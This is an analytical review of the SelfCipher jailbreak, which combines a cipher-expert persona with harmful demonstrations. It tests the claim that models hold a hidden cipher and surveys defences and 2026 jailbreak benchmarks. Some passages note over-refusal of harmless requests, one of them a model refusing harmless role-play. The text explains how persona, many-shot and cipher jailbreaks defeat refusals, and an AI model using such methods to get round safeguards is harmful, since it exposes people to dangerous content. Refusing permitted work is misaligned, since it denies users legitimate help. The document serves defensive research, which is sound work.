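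Another, simpler possibility is that the model responds to the added example instead of the user's question, because the question is no longer the last one in the prompt. But scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, which is evidence against this. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 9.0%.

### What a single direction leaves out

The results on role-play and demonstrations may seem to conflict because they come from different positions in the prompt. Under role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm contrast largely survived at the request but had faded at the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured the end of the prompt and found that demonstrations moved the hidden state to the harmless side of the map. The map can't show whether the model had stopped recognising harm or had only become less inclined to refuse, because the harmful requests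 used to draw it were also ones that the models normally refuse.

Demonstrations could still work differently from role-play. They come before the request, so they can change the hidden states at the request's tokens, which instructions placed after the request cannot do. Measuring the harm contrast at those tokens as demonstrations are added would show whether they change them.

A single scale of "refusal strength" fits the role-play results poorly, because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply, or it can continue the conversation and give harmless advice. Distance from the Assistant, the model's usual character, is also an incomplete measure, because the new character's values matter too. In one test on Qwen, Lu and colleagues had the model answer an unrelated question in character and then asked it a harmful one. Harmful answers were more common after roles further from the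 Assistant, but the correlation was moderate in all three models, between 0.39 and 0.52. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

None of these studies tested SelfCipher or any other prompt combining a role with a few demonstrations. SelfCipher's role, an expert in codes, would probably lie closer to the engineers and analysts near the Assistant's end of the axis than to the ghosts and bards at the other end. If so, SelfCipher probably doesn't work by moving the model far from the Assistant, and capping activations along the axis might do little to stop it.

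## Does the model hold a hidden cipher?

Yuan and colleagues called their prompt SelfCipher because they hoped it would evoke a cipher the model already had. As they describe it, the model would silently encipher the user's question and decipher its own answer, so the user would see only ordinary language. They write in the abstract that language models "seem to have" a secret cipher, and later make the stronger claim that SelfCipher's effectiveness implies one.

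### The grounds for the claim

Their main argument is SelfCipher's success. With no cipher anywhere in the prompt, GPT-4 behaved much as it did under a real one.

Yuan and colleagues compare the sentence that assigns the model the role of cipher expert to "let's think step by step", a phrase that improves a model's reasoning without teaching it anything. They suspected that the role sentence also triggers an ability the model already has. When they replaced the code with "English" and the unsafe answers almost disappeared, they took this as confirmation.

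"GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe" also reports that GPT-4 could exchange strings that look enciphered while the SelfCipher prompt was in place. The paper prints three: one of lower-case letters, one of digits and one of punctuation marks. Without the prompt, GPT-4 only replied that it couldn't assist.

Well-known ciphers worked and invented ones did not, so Yuan and colleagues infer that models learn about human ciphers in pre-training and then develop their own from that knowledge.

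The idea came from a 2023 study by Yimu Wang, Peng Shi and Hongyang Zhang. Yuan and colleagues summarise the study as finding that two older language models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, had a "secret language" that let them interpret absurd inputs as meaningful concepts.

### The hidden vocabulary of an image generator

A similar claim about OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, had already caused an argument in 2022. When asked for a picture containing words, DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish text. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used this gibberish as new prompts. For example, they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. One of the subtitles was "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and when they entered it as a prompt, DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds.

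Another nonsense phrase produced images of bugs or pests about half the time. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two phrases with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have developed its own vocabulary, but acknowledged that many gibberish strings led to random images and that reliable ones were hard to find. DALL-E 2 used another model, CLIP, to turn captions into vectors, and they conjectured that the vector for the first phrase might happen to lie close to the one for "bird".

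The analyst Benjamin Hilton objected that words in a language should keep their meaning in longer sentences. When he added "3d render" to the phrase for bugs, he got sea-related images, as The Independent reported. He thought most of the effect looked like random noise, though he agreed something was odd about the bird phrase.

Millière (2022) suggested in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that the birds appeared because CLIP splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and the opening pieces of "Apoploe" also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. He also built "uccoisegeljaros" from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced German-looking villages, although it contains no particular word. Some of his inventions did not carry over to other models.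 One made from words for "butterfly" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini.

Millière thought the term "hidden vocabulary" might be misleading, because a string that means nothing to a person can still share parts with words the model has seen. This may not explain the bird phrase, but it shows that a prompt can have a surprising and repeatable effect without a hidden vocabulary. Such an effect isn't enough to show that a model has a hidden cipher, either.

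### Three readings of SelfCipher

The secret-cipher hypothesis, taken literally, is that the model re-encodes text in a private code. Alternatively, the prompt may lead the model to represent a situation, such as a coded exchange or a character who answers anything, and to respond in a way that fits it. There may also be no dedicated internal state, and many ordinary cues in the prompt may each make a refusal a little less likely.

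| | Private code | Represented situation | Many cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of wording | Only words that evoke the code should work | Any wording that conveys the situation should work | Each change should have its own effect, and the effects should accumulate |
| Hidden states at the request | The request should take a different form from a plain one, perhaps hiding the harm | The request should keep its meaning, with an added signal for the situation | The request should keep its meaning, and no single signal should explain most of the effect |
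| Transfer to real ciphers | Disabling the model's decoding should also stop SelfCipher | The signal should weaken refusals under a real cipher without helping the model decode it | Only parts that the prompts share, such as harmful demonstrations, should carry over |

### Is there any sign of a code?

Every language model has a private code in a loose sense, because it turns all text into hidden states that people can't read directly. But it also does this with harmful requests in plain text, which it refuses. The secret-cipher hypothesis therefore has to mean that SelfCipher makes the model encode text differently from usual.

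The conversation doesn't require a hidden cipher, because the question and the answer are both in ordinary language. Enciphering the question and deciphering the answer would add two steps that cancel out. These steps could explain a missed refusal only if the part of the model that triggers refusals failed to detect harm in the enciphered question, while the part that writes the answer could still interpret it.

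The trial in which a nonsense word worked in place of "cipher" is also evidence against a private code, since a made-up word seems unlikely to evoke one, though that trial used only one question. The test with "English" shows that the content of the role instructions matters. This could be because "cipher" evokes a private code, or because it conveys some other idea that "English" doesn't.

The harmless demonstrations are stronger evidence against a hidden cipher. If the role instructions switched on a cipher that hid requests from the model's safety training, three harmless demonstrations should have left it on. Instead, they almost eliminated unsafe answers. They fell well short of that under the Caesar cipher, where the request really was encoded, though ASCII was an exception.

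The odd-looking strings would be the best evidence for a code if someone could decode them. Yuan and colleagues describe them as pairs of questions and answers, but they print only one string for each pair and give no translation. The strings may also be too short to test. A substitution cipher for English has 26! possible keys, so identifying one takes about 88 bits of information. At roughly 3.2 bits per letter of English text, it takes about 28 letters before only one key is likely to produce sensible English. The string of letters has 23, so even a plausible translation would prove little. A model can also easily produce text that only looks enciphered.

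The failed ciphers don't clearly support the hypothesis either. They show that GPT-4 needed to know a cipher from pre-training to use it, and it would have had to learn a private code in some similar way. Three demonstrations in plain English couldn't teach it one. *EsoLang-Bench*, which tests models on obscure programming languages, reports a similar limit. Models that scored 85% to 95% on standard coding tests scored at most 11% on these languages, and adding worked examples made no significant difference. The paper concludes that in-context learning mostly activates what a model learned in training.

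Research from 2025 also found that models handled ciphers poorly. In one example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), a Gemini model had to decipher a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9. It got the end right but turned the beginning into "the construction of blue box9". Worked examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score for identifying the cipher only from 0.34 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that models reasoned poorly in ciphers even when they could translate them accurately.

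With SelfCipher, GPT-4 showed almost no such loss on general instructions. One might expect a similar loss if SelfCipher made the model think in a cipher, so this is evidence against a private code that resembles human ciphers, such as one that replaces letters. It is much weaker evidence against a code that formed during training and suits the model's own way of processing text, because nobody knows how much loss using one would cause.

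### The best case for a private code

Models do respond consistently to text that people can't read. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes a search for gibberish prompts that make a model produce a text chosen in advance. The search found such prompts, although a model given random tokens usually replies that the question makes no sense. The successful prompts had some structure, being less predictable than normal language but more predictable than random strings.

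*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that strings of this sort can convey the same information to many different models. Models fine-tuned on instructions written this way also learned to follow instructions about as well as models trained on the ordinary versions. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues from earlier results with nonsense prompts that a model trained on English also learns a secret language as a side effect, whereas a child who learns English does not.

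Some evidence suggests that models can decode a new cipher internally. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some of the tokens in a prompt's examples with other tokens. It compared replacements that followed a reversible rule, from which a reader could in principle recover the original, with replacements that did not. Six models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible rule on four datasets, and an analysis of the models' internals also found signs of decoding.

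So it isn't far-fetched that a model could respond to text no person could read, and this is the strongest argument for taking the secret-cipher hypothesis seriously. But in all these studies the strange text was in the prompt, and SelfCipher's prompt contains none. The explanation in *Unnatural Languages* is also more ordinary than knowledge of a second language, since the models seem to filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the words that remain.

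An internal code need not leave any trace in the text, but then the evidence for it has to come from hidden states. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) suggests what to look for in its study of models trained to keep secrets, such as a word that the model could hint at but not say. The secret could often be recovered from the hidden states, especially at the token that opens the assistant's turn, although the signal's strength varied greatly between models. Nobody has reported anything similar for SelfCipher.

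### How a prompt can become a vector

The idea that the model represents a situation requires fewer new assumptions than the idea of a hidden cipher, because Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a prompt's demonstrations can be compressed into a single vector. In their example, the prompt pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", then ends with "Corn" and an arrow, and the model answers "Yellow".

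To find out whether the model had stored the rule separately from the question, Hendel and colleagues ran the demonstrations with a different final word, "Plum". They copied the hidden state at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn" and an arrow, without demonstrations, and put the copied state in place of the arrow's own. If the model still answers "Yellow", the copied state must contain the rule. In symbols,

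T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ(S))

where T is the model's normal answer to the demonstrations S and the question x, θ(S) is the copied state, called a task vector, and f is the rest of the computation, which no longer has access to S.

Across 18 simple tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, this method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. Without the demonstrations or the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. When Hendel and colleagues demonstrated one task in the prompt but inserted the vector for another, the model mostly did the vector's task. For example, when the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for uppercase letters, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time.

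Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such information to particular attention heads. They gave the model demonstrations with shuffled answers, which show no usable rule. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output under correct demonstrations and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

effect of a head = P(right answer, output replaced) − P(right answer, output unchanged)

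In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 10 most influential of the 448 heads. Adding it to prompts without demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. On Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer correctly with ten demonstrations.

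Function vectors also worked in sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence whose opening called for a word's meaning, the vector for opposites raised the rate at which it gave the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

By analogy, SelfCipher's prompt could produce a vector that amounts to "answer this kind of question in this kind of conversation". The model wouldn't need to encode anything. GPT-4's misreading of "That test was a breeze" as a message about a mission fits this idea, since the model treated a readable sentence as part of a coded exchange, but that was only one answer in a hundred. The model would also have to represent something more specific than a coded exchange, such as a coded exchange with someone who helps with crimes, because harmless demonstrations didn't work.

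The analogy is limited because Hendel and colleagues studied simple tasks with one-token answers, while a harmful answer is usually several sentences long. The prompt also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism behind task vectors poorly understood, and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations.

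SelfCipher's role and demonstrations may produce different kinds of vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions as well as from demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of prompt relied on partly different attention heads, and using both vectors together gave an additional benefit. This would be consistent with a prompt whose instructions and examples work much better together. It also makes representing a situation harder to distinguish from responding to many cues, because a single vector could itself be a sum of separate contributions.

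### Could ordinary cues be enough?

SelfCipher's instructions, its claim about a code and its harmful demonstrations could each make the model less likely to refuse, even if the model has no internal state dedicated to a cipher. Their effects could add up on the log-odds scale.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studies a different readable jailbreak by switching off individual attention heads while a model processes the prompts. The attack succeeded more often without some heads, so those heads normally support refusal. It succeeded less often without certain others, which the researchers call continuation heads because they support carrying on with the text. On this account, a jailbreak changes the balance between two tendencies the model already has, without any code.

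The test with "English" fits poorly with the idea that many small cues add up. In English, changing the name of the code cut GPT-4's log-odds of an unsafe answer by about 5.5, as much as removing the role instructions entirely, so this one cue accounted for nearly all of the instructions' effect. In Chinese, the remaining instructions kept more than half of their effect, as one would expect if several cues contributed.

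The English result may also exaggerate the importance of the word "cipher", because its replacement, "English", marks the conversation as normal and could make the model more likely to refuse. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version that named neither a cipher nor a language. That test would show how much of the drop came from removing "cipher" and how much from adding "English".

### Experiments that could decide

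No one appears to have published a direct test of what SelfCipher does to a model's hidden states. Outside researchers can't run one on GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights, but they could use an open model on which the prompt works. The best candidate may be a version of Llama 3 70B with only basic safety training, since SelfCipher succeeded about half the time on one such model but never on Meta's official version. Comparing the two models' hidden states would help separate changes that cause compliance from those that any mention of a cipher produces.

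Researchers could test for the private code without access to hidden states. They could ask a model under the SelfCipher prompt to encode a few hundred long, harmless sentences, then ask the same model to decode the results in a new conversation. If it recovered the sentences far more often than by guessing, it would have a usable code. Failure wouldn't rule out a code that exists only inside the model, but the odd strings would no longer be evidence for one.

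The most informative experiment would adapt the test in which Hendel and colleagues combined one task's demonstrations with another task's vector. Researchers would run two versions of the SelfCipher prompt, one that names a code and one that names English, and copy hidden states from the first into the second. They could measure the effect as

share recovered = (L_swapped − L_English) / (L_code − L_English)

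where each L is the log-odds of an unsafe answer. With GPT-4's rates of 70.9% and 1.0%, L_code is about 0.9 and L_English about −4.6. If the swap raised the unsafety rate to 38%, its log-odds would be −0.5 and the share recovered would be about 75%.

Where the swap works would matter as much as whether it works. If one state at the start of the answer recovered most of the effect, even after researchers averaged it over unrelated harmless requests, that would favour the explanation that the model represents a situation. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which a task vector has formed only if it performs nearly as well as the demonstrations and better than a prompt without them. If researchers had to copy states from many positions and each added a little, the combined effect of many cues would be the better explanation. If the model used a private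 code, the states at the request's own tokens should matter most.

Finding a signal for "coded exchange" wouldn't show that it affects the model's answers, because any model that reads the word "cipher" will represent it somehow. Newer tools that describe hidden states in words would have the same problem. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a second model trained to answer questions about the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. It could sometimes tell from Llama's hidden states on a jailbreak prompt what Llama was about to do. A tool like this could suggest which situation SelfCipher evokes, but researchers would still have to add or remove the signal and see whether the model's answers changed.

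Another experiment would test whether the hidden states at the request still show that it is harmful. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to separate plain harmful requests from matched harmless ones, and then apply it under SelfCipher. The result would be more informative than it was for the role-play wrappers because SelfCipher puts the role and demonstrations before the request, whereas some of the wrappers' instructions came after it and couldn't affect its hidden states. If the probe still works, the model hasn't hidden the harm by re-encoding the request. If it fails, researchers should train a second probe on SelfCipher prompts. If the second probe works, the information is still there in another form. That would be the first real evidence for a private code, although a simpler shift in the hidden states could also make the first probe fail.

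Real ciphers would provide the comparison. This measurement seems feasible, since *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a probe that detects harmful content even in ciphers it wasn't trained on. Researchers have also traced decoding in *ALICE* (2025), a network built to solve substitution ciphers, by reading its best guess at each layer and using probes to find what information each layer contained. The same methods could locate the layers and heads that a chat model uses to decode a Caesar cipher. If switching those off stopped the Caesar attack but left SelfCipher working, SelfCipher would not depend on the components that the model uses for real ciphers.

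## How well does the technique work on current models, and what reduces it?

Most of the experiments so far used models their developers have since replaced. SelfCipher's 70.9% comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and by April 2024 a similar prompt succeeded on only 6.5% of questions with GPT-4 Turbo. Companies now train their models against jailbreaks and put separate filters around them. The tests they publish mostly use attacks much stronger than a persona and a few examples.

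### What the tests of 2026 measure

In 2023, twenty plain demonstrations drew harmful answers from GPT-4 81% of the time. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026), a paper from the security vendor Adversa AI, found that plain question-and-answer demonstrations never worked on GPT-5.4, but a reframed version sometimes did. It also found that six of ten OpenAI models resisted throughout.

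GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use harder attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that protect the public product.

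OpenAI acknowledges that this design partly caused the older models' low scores. If the cybersecurity figures come from the same kind of prompt, the gap between 59% and 91.5% exaggerates the improvement. Astra would probably refuse more than 91.5% of amateurs' persona prompts, since a model built to find jailbreaks should write better jailbreaks than an amateur. But this is a guess, because OpenAI groups these tests by type of harm, not by technique.

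In a second test, the attacker can read Astra's answers and change its approach over several turns. If the attacker gets n attempts, Astra passes only if all n fail, so the test gets harder as n grows. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, with stricter filters on Fable. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Many role-play prompts contain such claims, such as the wrappers that presented a request as a simulated attack to test defences.

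FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

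Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. In reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's rates were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries at 1.4%, or in 12 tries at 5.7%. Real attempts aren't independent, but these safeguards also weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's results, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

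Expert attacks take much longer than copying a prompt from a forum. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

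None of these figures isolates the effect of a role, a few demonstrations or the two together, and there seems to be no public SelfCipher result for a 2026 flagship model. The simple form of the technique probably fails most of the time on the best-protected models. A persona may still help as part of a longer attack, but the attack's overall success rate can't show how much the persona contributes.

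A model could also score perfectly on any of these tests by refusing everything. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore measures both whether models answer harmless requests and whether their refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Each defence should be tested for both too, especially to see whether it blocks harmless requests from people who write fiction, use role-play or teach a model by example.

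### Training on long attacks and cleaning the input

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on only about 4,000 examples, after which adding more demonstrations to the prompt no longer made the attack much more effective. Half of the attack examples wrote the invented conversation with the model's real role markers, and the other half used made-up labels inside the user's message. They trained the model only on the proper reply that ended each attack. They also mixed in ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to chat or to learn from examples in the prompt.

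Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence they call input sanitization, which doesn't change the model. A company that hosts a model can strip the special role markers from whatever a user types, so that an attacker has to use imitation labels instead.

The table shows the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token of a harmful or insulting answer when the prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit. Higher values mean the model was less likely to give that answer.

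| Test set | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Insults | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The value on the first set was −0.11 with neither defence. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the combination works best, but training provides most of the gain over cleaning alone. Adding cleaning to the trained model made a significant difference on three of the four sets.

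Small differences on this scale can matter a lot in practice. When the researchers had the untrained model write full answers to the longest attacks, cleaning alone eliminated the jailbreaks on three of the four sets. Cleaning may not work as well elsewhere. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack with insulting demonstrations more effective.

How well cleaning works also depends on how the attacker reaches the model. It works when someone types an invented conversation into a single message, but not when someone submits invented assistant messages through an API. A provider could refuse such messages, but that would stop developers from using them for ordinary few-shot prompts.

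Ackerman and Panickssery project that, after training, jailbreaks would reappear at about 256 demonstrations on the first set, where demonstrations still had some effect. That is roughly 32,000 tokens, four times their model's context limit but less than half the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. The projection relies on a rough estimate of where jailbreaks begin. On the other three sets, additional demonstrations no longer made the bad answers more likely, so no such point can be projected.

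The measured side effects were small. The trained model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than the original did, and it refused 200 harmful ones about as often as before. Ackerman and Panickssery also report that it could still learn a new task from examples, labeling the digits in strings of ones and zeros. They did not test fiction, so we don't know how the trained model would respond to a novelist who pastes in forty exchanges between two criminals and asks for the next one, a request that looks rather like a many-shot attack.

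### Safe roles and safety tasks in the system prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still write its system prompt. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of system prompt, one that gives the model a safe role and one that gives it a safety task, and found that adding demonstrations of refusal affected them differently.

Wang and colleagues report that, across four benchmarks, the demonstrations raised the share of safe responses under the role prompt by 2.0 points on average and 4.5 at most. Under the task prompt, they lowered that share by 6.6 points on average and 21.2 at most.

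Their explanation for the first result is the Bayesian one, in which each refusal is further evidence that the safe assistant is speaking. A task instruction, they argue, works differently because the model has to keep attending to it, and the examples compete for that attention. If the instruction is L₀ tokens long and the examples are L_F tokens long, its share of the attention falls roughly in proportion to

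L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

With a 50-token instruction and 450 tokens of examples, the share falls to a tenth of what it was.

This argument also applies to a role. "You are a safe assistant" is a short piece of text at the start of the prompt too, and the same 450 tokens would dilute it just as much. Wang and colleagues add that models use information in the middle of a long prompt poorly, but text added after an instruction doesn't move the instruction away from the beginning, and another of their theorems gives the earliest tokens an advantage. The difference between the two kinds of prompt may be real, but the theory doesn't explain it.

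They advise combining a safe role with demonstrations and avoiding demonstrations with a safety task. The second recommendation has better support. On AdvBench, adding demonstrations to the role made two of the five models less safe, so a developer should test the combination on their own model. The position of the examples also matters, as the In-Context Defense and SafeEnd showed.

System prompts still help on much stronger models. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. These instructions only work against an attacker if the model follows them over a user who tries to cancel them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts in its automated tests. But a user can ask the model to play a character without contradicting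 the system prompt, so a high score on these tests doesn't rule out a persona jailbreak.

Developers can mostly control the drawbacks of a system prompt. A company that runs an interactive story can write safety instructions that leave room for villains. Giving the model the role of a safe assistant is harder, because it can't easily play both that role and the innkeeper the story needs. An instruction about what the innkeeper may reveal would fit better, but demonstrations weakened that kind of task prompt. A developer who also uses example dialogue to set the innkeeper's voice would have to check that the dialogue and the instruction work together.

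### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to consider safety rules in it. OpenAI described one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes reasoning that applies the policy. Another model selects the good examples. OpenAI then trains the model on the selected reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so it must recall the rules. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy scores its answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

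Reasoning could plausibly help against role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the signal of harm was often still present at the request but faded before the answer began. A model that reasons first can restate the request between those two points, without the role-play. In the earlier example of the village gossip and the detective novel, it might write that the user wants a gossipy summary, that the summary would name the murderer, and that the rules forbid revealing the ending. The rule would then appear immediately before the answer. No one seems to have measured whether this makes the signal of harm stronger there.

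OpenAI still says that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. But it attributes Astra's high refusal rates to robustness training in general, so those rates don't show how much reasoning contributes.

Reasoning without suitable training can make a model easier to jailbreak. Wang and colleagues found that models were more vulnerable in reasoning mode under every defence they tried. A model can also acknowledge a risk in its reasoning and still give harmful help, as in the role-play study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite.

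This defence may suit fiction better than the other defences do, since a model that reasons about what an answer would enable can tell a frightening scene from usable instructions. Developers don't have to train it to treat role-play itself as a warning sign, as seems to have happened with Claude v1.3, which refused a harmless request because it came with a role-play prompt.

OpenAI's scoring also allows partial answers. Its main measure is the rate of safe completions, which counts a response as safe if it contains nothing the policy forbids, whether or not the model refuses. A model can therefore continue a story while leaving out the dangerous detail. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Some limits apply only to particular users. For example, OpenAI trained Astra not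 to take part in romantic role-play with people known or predicted to be under 18, but didn't have to impose that limit on adults.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power, because the model has to generate it before the user sees an answer. A company that already offers a reasoning model uses much of that time and computing power anyway.

### Filters that read the prompt and the answer

A persona changes what the chat model is likely to write, but it doesn't have that effect on a second program that reads the answer. A filter that checks whether an answer names the murderer can catch the name whether the model is playing a gossip, a librarian or a pirate. The check doesn't depend on why the model failed to refuse, so it can also catch answers elicited by demonstrations.

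Anthropic introduced filters of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. A language model uses the list to generate many example prompts and answers, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the prompt. Another checks the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway through if harmful content appears after a harmless opening.

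In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people still got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. The first version classified the answer separately from the prompt, so a dangerous answer could look harmless if the prompt had set up harmless words to stand for dangerous ones. The new version classifies the prompt and answer together. To save compute, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system includes a probe of the chat model's hidden states. Anthropic reported that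 the system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run its full exchange classifier on everything, that it refused 0.05% of production traffic, and that 1,700 hours of expert attacks found one high-risk weakness.

These small percentages apply to a great deal of traffic. In a million harmless conversations, an increase of 0.38 points means 3,800 additional refusals, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The rates also depend on where the company sets the threshold. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless work. These classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's checks may interrupt legitimate tasks that appear to have little to do with cybersecurity.

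Attackers have adapted to filters too. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the two attacks that targeted Anthropic's classifier usually got past it. Companies therefore keep the model's own refusals as a separate layer.

A content filter should interfere little with most fiction. A thriller can include a poisoner as long as the character doesn't explain a working method. Ordinary few-shot prompts should also pass, since their examples are harmless. But a filter could block a moderator who needs to show the model dangerous text to explain what to flag. Activation capping, which holds the model near its usual character, seems more likely than a filter to interfere with writing a convincing villain, and the tests that showed no loss of ability didn't include role-play.

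The additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 concern high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, a narrow scope that keeps false alarms rare but leaves other harmful content uncovered. The personas that Shah and colleagues tested were most effective at producing xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, and nearly every answer in the domains of insults and mental health was unsafe under the cipher prompts. A weapons filter would let all of that through. A broader filter would have to distinguish a bigoted speech by a character in a novel from propaganda attributed to a character, even though the words can be identical.

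Filters also protect only the copies of a model that a company runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter or the system prompt. Safety training stays in the weights, but it isn't permanent. In tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the DAN prompt became more effective as ordinary, harmless fine-tuning went on.
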